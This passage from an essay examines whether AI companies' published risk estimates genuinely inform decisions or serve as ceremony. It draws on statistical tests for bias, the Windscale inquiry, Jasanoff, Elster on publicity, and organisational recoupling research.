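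Many comparable cases can provide much stronger evidence than one. Suppose an honest estimator errs on the convenient side half of the time and a biased one does so 70% of the time. If the outsider again starts undecided, one convenient error raises the probability of bias only to 58%. If 14 out of 20 errors are convenient, the probability is 84%, and if 35 out of 50 are, it is 98%. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is not true when a recession affects every loan at once.

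Only a few comparable assessments exist for AI. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined an argument that the risk from two early models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic has since published two full risk reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, so outsiders can compare the companies under similar conditions.

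A longer series of ratings would help outsiders see whether worse ratings lead to different decisions. It would not reveal bias in the ratings themselves, because nobody has observed the catastrophes they describe. Developers could address this by also publishing forecasts that they can check within months, such as how many serious security incidents a new model will cause in its first 90 days.

Researchers could also check whether estimates cluster just below a threshold. A single estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2 proves nothing. But if honest estimates near the limit are equally likely to fall just above or just below it, the chance that at least 11 out of 12 fall below is about 0.3%. An effective limit could produce the same pattern, however, because a company that takes the limit seriously will keep adding safeguards until its model passes.

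### Motives, firm conclusions and secrets

People usually have several motives for a decision and may not know which one settled it. Boswell points out that an organisation can use research for show without conscious calculation, as a procedure everyone takes for granted. NASA's officials seem to have deceived themselves in a similar way. On an earlier shuttle flight, hot gas had eroded a booster seal to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment. Officials called this "a safety factor of three", although the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all.

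The tests avoid part of this difficulty because they are mostly about what would have changed a decision. A researcher may be able to show that no estimate would have stopped a launch, even if they don't know whether the managers were lying to the public or to themselves.

A harder objection is that a well-founded conclusion can also stay the same when new estimates arrive. Suppose a company will release a model only if the risk is below 1%. It believes there is a 95% chance that the risk is 0.2% and a 5% chance that it is 3%. A test that is right 80% of the time then indicates the higher figure. The company's average estimate rises from 0.34% to 0.69%, so it should still release the model. To an outsider, the company seems to have ignored a bad result. If a second, equally accurate and independent test also indicates 3%, the average rises to 1.5% and the company should not release the model.

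Outsiders can ask a company that is confident its AI poses little risk how much contrary evidence would change its mind. A company that used its risk estimates to make decisions should be able to answer, and should act differently once that evidence arrives. If it explains away one bad result after another, its confidence becomes much harder to defend.

Secrecy is hard to interpret too, because a company may hide evidence either to avoid embarrassment or for good security reasons. An evaluator with access can help by telling readers how much the hidden material matters. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the assessment of four companies earlier that year, METR had been able to say that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

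A company could also give an evaluator a sealed, dated copy of its estimate and its intended response before making a decision. The evaluator could later tell outsiders whether the company had kept to its plan without revealing the sensitive details, though outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator.

Finally, people can accuse someone of using a risk estimate to justify a decision just to dismiss the estimate. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for treating warnings that AI could cause human extinction as a sleight of hand that helped technology companies attract investment. He argues that institutions should filter out attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless those motives affect the credibility of the advice. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic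 warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". He may have been right, but his doubts about Anthropic's sincerity are not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a stronger criticism because he grants that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects to letting companies competing for customers and investment set the pace of AI development, whatever their leaders believe.

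An outsider can't tell how wrong a low risk estimate is from the motive for giving it. NASA's managers and the AEC's commissioners both wanted the public to believe their technology was safe. The managers' estimate of the shuttle's risk was more than a thousand times too low, but the AEC's study corrected an estimate that had been too optimistic.

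## Is it wrong to justify a decision with a risk estimate?

A government or company can decide first and still defend the decision with a risk estimate in good faith. Judges often know how they will rule before they finish writing their reasons, and few people call this dishonest, because the losing side can read the reasons and appeal. Some judges also describe opinions that "won't write", meaning that they try to defend their first view, find that they can't, and change their minds. Whether a government or company does anything wrong depends partly on what it owes the people affected, and partly on whether the estimate addresses their objections.

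### Reasons that people can attack

People who restrict or endanger others owe them reasons. An estimate published with its calculations is a useful reason because opponents can check it for mistakes. The railways could make the Army Corps of Engineers defend its freight forecasts, but they could have done little against an official who appealed only to his own judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction probabilities relies on this duty to explain as well as on the forecasts' unreliability. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs "that reasonable people can reject". A government that acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public, which it can do only if the forecaster has explained it first. Someone who gives odds on a horse race has no such duty, because anyone can ignore the tip. The duty is greatest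 when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall on some people more than others. For example, a government that banned companies from releasing publicly downloadable AI models would be asking the people who benefit from those models to give them up because of a speculative risk.

This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, Rawls wanted people to defend the use of political power only with reasons that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. One objection is that this encourages insincerity. A Christian who opposes abortion on religious grounds has to find another argument, and may offer one she does not believe. A politician who wants to ban superintelligence because he thinks it would make human life meaningless might cite the risk of extinction instead. If his argument about extinction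 is sound, voters can use it to judge the ban even if it isn't why he wants one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric". They examine why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low, because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates. They would scrutinise low estimates just as closely if somebody used those to justify restrictions. They ask for less justification when the stakes are lower, such as when a government prepares for economic disruption, and they accept that companies may find forecasts helpful in private decisions.

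But a company that releases a dangerous model also puts other people at risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For instance, drivers endanger pedestrians, but pedestrians also benefit from traffic when they take buses and receive deliveries. On this view, an AI developer owes a justification to everyone it endangers, including people who never use its products. American law has put a similar burden on drug companies since 1938, requiring them to show that a new drug is safe before selling it.

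When estimates are unreliable, a decision can depend entirely on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a release is acceptable if the risk is below 1%, but experts can only say that the risk is between 0.1% and 5%. If critics have to prove that it is above 1%, they fail and the company releases the model. If the company has to prove that it is below 1%, it fails and has to wait. The evidence is the same in both cases. Deciding who has the burden means judging whether it would be worse to release a model that is too risky or to delay one that is acceptable, and estimating the risk can't settle that.

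There are good reasons to demand strong evidence from the state, which can fine or imprison people. Almost everything people do puts others at slight risk, so a society that made them disprove every imagined danger would permit almost nothing. This is an argument for requiring some evidence of danger before a developer has to answer it, but it doesn't show that critics should always bear the burden of proof. Developers also hold most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted much of the material about its progress that METR had found most informative, so the public could hardly have proved a case against the company on its own.

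In 1795, Immanuel Kant wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. This test helps to identify dishonest justifications. A company could openly say that it would release a model at any plausible level of risk, and explain why. But if it planned to release the model whatever the estimate, and to publish the estimate only if it was low, it could not announce that plan, because the estimate would then reassure nobody.

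Passing the test does not make a principle just, because a despot with overwhelming power can announce an unjust rule and still enforce it. A police raid may also be justified even though announcing its date would ruin it. The test therefore applies to a company's general rule for using estimates, and the company can keep some security details secret without failing the test.

### What the Windscale inquiry left out

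A company could be honest about its rule, show its working and still not address what people object to. In *Rationality and Ritual*, Brian Wynne argued that this happened at a British public inquiry in 1977.

British Nuclear Fuels wanted to build a plant at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to extract plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. According to the *IAEA Bulletin*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the company applied separately for the less controversial parts of its plans and got preliminary permission for them on 1 March. On 25 March the environment secretary, Peter Shore, took over the decision about the plant itself and ordered an inquiry, which heard evidence from June to November. A judge, Roger Parker, ran the inquiry with two expert assessors. One of them, Edward Pochin, had chaired the international commission whose radiation limits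 some objectors disputed, although neither assessor played a leading part. Parker recommended building the plant, and Parliament approved it in May 1978.

Wynne, who had represented a group of objectors at the inquiry, later compared the objectors' arguments with Parker's treatment of them. Parker's report reduced the decision to three questions: whether Britain should reprocess this type of fuel at all, whether to do so at Windscale, and whether to make the plant about twice as big so that it could also take foreign fuel. Many objectors worried more broadly that the plant was a step towards an economy that ran on plutonium, with a new generation of "fast" reactors, a greater danger of nuclear weapons spreading, and more policing to protect the material. They also doubted that such a secretive industry deserved their trust.

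Parker heard evidence on these subjects, but he treated the fast reactors as a separate decision for later, and he treated doubts about the industry largely as claims of fact that witnesses could prove or disprove. In Wynne's view, this left no place for the objection that Britain was committing itself to a future it had not chosen. Objectors could dispute the answers to the inquiry's questions, but they had little influence over what those questions were. Wynne called the inquiry a ritual because its court-like procedure presented the decision as the product of impartial reasoning.

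Wynne was on the losing side, and another reader of the same record could conclude that Parker understood the objections and rejected them. But even if Parker was entirely right about the radiation risk, that would not have settled whether Britain needed the plutonium. Later events suggest that this broader question was at least a good one. The plant opened in 1994, the year Britain shut its last fast reactor, and closed in 2018. It and an older plant left Britain with about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, which the government decided in 2025 to immobilise for disposal.

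Wynne made a similar argument about BSE, or mad cow disease. Risk assessors treated it as a defined problem of beef safety, but the public was also arguing about industrial farming and how close government ministries were to the industries they sponsored. The same mismatch can occur with AI. A developer rates one model at a time, while many critics object to the whole attempt to build superintelligence, or to private companies deciding how fast it should go. A "low" rating may be correct for every model so far and still not address those objections.

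### Policy choices inside an estimate

Even when people agree on the question, experts make policy choices while answering it. Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990) examines the scientific committees that advise American regulators. One of its cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ban Alar because animal studies suggested that it caused cancer. The agency's scientific advisers said the studies were too weak to support a risk assessment, and the agency let growers keep using Alar while the manufacturer did more tests. The advisers' scientific judgment about the studies did much to settle the policy question of whether people should keep eating the chemical until better studies arrived.

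Jasanoff concluded that scientists and officials negotiate the boundary between facts and policy, and that calling something "science" puts it beyond the reach of non-scientists. She did not conclude that scientific advice is just politics. In her cases, advice was most likely to be accepted when advisers and officials worked out the boundary together rather than pretending it was obvious.

An AI risk estimate depends on similar choices about which harms count and over what period. Suppose everyone agrees that each year AI has a 0.01% chance of causing human extinction, a 0.1% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity, and a 1% chance of doing at least $100 billion of damage. Each figure includes the worse outcomes listed before it.

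| Harm that counts | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity | 0.5% | 7% |
| At least $100 billion of damage | 5% | 53% |

The highest figure is about 1,000 times the lowest, although nobody disagrees about the facts. A company with a 1% limit could pass or fail depending on which figure it reported. None of these figures includes harms such as lost jobs or surveillance, which some people might consider more important than a small risk of extinction.

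A risk estimate also depends on what precautions forecasters assume people will take. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology gave the example of asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of one wiping out humanity would be close to zero, but people would still need to prepare. The reader doubted that anyone could define a baseline without precautions for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of improving the product. Forecasters can at least state their assumptions, as Saeri and colleagues did by asking their panel for estimates with and without new precautions.

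It is harder to say who should make these choices. Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) warned that referring technical decisions to the widest democratic process risks "technological paralysis", while relying on the best expert advice "invites popular opposition". They wanted clearer criteria for who has relevant expertise. Wynne replied the following year that this took for granted which questions the experts were supposed to answer. For AI, elected officials could choose which harms and what time span to consider, and forecasters could estimate the probabilities. This would settle the choices in the table, but Jasanoff's cases suggest that forecasters would soon face others the officials had not foreseen.

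### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

If someone publishes a risk estimate for show, others may later hold them to it. The political theorist Jon Elster described a similar effect in public debate, which he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Politicians with an audience can't easily say that they want something because it benefits them, so they argue that it serves the public good. Large parties that would gain from majority voting, for example, say that it produces stable governments.

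Once people have argued from a principle, they face what Elster calls a consistency constraint. If they drop the principle as soon as it stops suiting them, they look opportunistic, so they may have to stick to it even when it works against them. They may also come to believe it, because people find it uncomfortable to keep saying one thing and thinking another. Elster adds that a few people who sincerely care about the public interest can be enough to start the process, but without any, nobody would gain by pretending to care.

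Elster compared the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly of 1789, which met in public. The Americans had excellent discussions and also bargained hard. The French spoke only of the public interest, but many of them voted against their convictions because they feared the crowds. Meeting in public changed what people said, but it didn't always improve their decisions.

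Other researchers have found the opposite of what Elster's theory predicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nina Eliasoph observed that activists talked about justice and the common good in private but used more self-interested arguments in public. Daniel Naurin found a similar pattern among industry lobbyists in the European Union. The members of a lobby group may expect to hear their lobbyist fight for them, so the effect of speaking in public probably depends on what the audience wants.

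Publicity can also make people stubborn. James Madison said that if the delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 had committed themselves in public, they would have felt bound to defend their first opinions. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that central bankers were less likely to voice dissent when the public could read their remarks. In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys accepts that openness can damage discussion but thinks the ideal of public deliberation still justifies openness.

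These effects matter differently for a limit and for an estimate. Suppose an AI company announces that it will release a model only if the risk is below 1%, and publishes an estimate of 0.6%. If the same method gives 1.4% for its next model, the company must hold the model back or explain in public why it has changed the limit or the method. A company that had only promised to keep risk "low" could seem consistent much more easily. But publishing the 0.6% estimate might also make the first company's staff reluctant to admit that the first model was more dangerous than they thought. Elster recommended a mixture of secrecy and publicity for writing constitutions, and a company could do something similar by announcing the limit early, letting its assessors argue in private, and then publishing their result along with any dissent.

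### When a ceremony becomes real

Organisations can also close the gap between their official procedures and their actual work, a process sociologists call recoupling. In a 2010 article, Tim Hallett studied this at an urban elementary school where teachers had long run their classrooms much as they liked, whatever the official policy. Then a new principal took accountability seriously and enforced it. According to the summary in Carrigan's *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), teachers' everyday work came to match the policy, but they experienced the supposedly rational reform as "turmoil".

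Cleckner and Hallett explain in *Inhabited Institutionalism* that enforcing a procedure can cause conflict, especially if the people who have to follow it think it is ineffective or insincere. Engineers at an AI company who tolerated a safety review while it was a formality might well resist it once somebody used it to delay their work. Their complaints would be some evidence that the review had begun to matter.

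An organisation may need to hire people to keep up appearances, and some of them may believe in the work. In 2010, András Tilcsik described this happening in a post-communist government agency. Its managers officially adopted a rule-based way of setting budgets but kept using their own discretion. The newer staff who handled the official method favoured it, and as they gained influence, the agency began to follow it. Not every such employee has this effect. Vo, Culié and Mounoud criticise earlier research for treating these employees as either "ceremonial props" or agents of change, with nothing in between.

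Wendy Espeland's *The Struggle for Water* (1998) shows what such staff can achieve and what their numbers can leave out. The US Bureau of Reclamation had long wanted to build the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded most of a Yavapai reservation. A 1970 environmental law required federal agencies to analyse the effects of their projects, so the bureau hired people with new skills to do it. The new staff developed a formal method for comparing the dam with its alternatives and took the comparison seriously, although many of the older engineers were devoted to the dam. The government dropped the dam in 1981. The Yavapai had wanted this result, but they objected to the method because it treated their land, which they regarded as part of who they were, as something to trade against other benefits.

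In other cases the procedure remained a performance. Duncan and Everitt studied how school principals carried out state-required teacher evaluations. To spare teachers stress, principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show", a lesson that followed district policy but differed from their usual teaching. Hallett's principal, by contrast, wanted the policy to change everyday work. An outside evaluator who visits an AI company only for a scheduled test could see a performance like the one these teachers gave.

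Courts and outside reviewers can make it harder to ignore a procedure, but their power varies. Judges required American agencies to put a value on carbon emissions, though at first a trivial value was enough. Nuclear regulators changed their priorities only after outside criticism of WASH-1400 and the accident at Three Mile Island.

Anthropic's old promise to pause training had some of these supports, but no outsider could enforce it. When the company dropped the promise, it did have to explain why, as Elster's consistency constraint requires, but pointing to competitors was enough. A promise is unlikely to bind a company for long if the company can withdraw it and its audience accepts the excuse.

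An organisation can also follow a procedure that doesn't help it reach its goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed research on decoupling and argued that outside pressure increasingly makes organisations do what their policies say. They think the more common problem now is a gap between means and ends, in which people follow a policy faithfully although nobody knows whether it works. Such organisations become more complicated, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their main purpose. For example, an AI company could delay a model because of a bad test result, as its framework required, even though the test had little to do with whether people could control the model. The estimate would have informed the decision without making the people it was meant to protect any safer.
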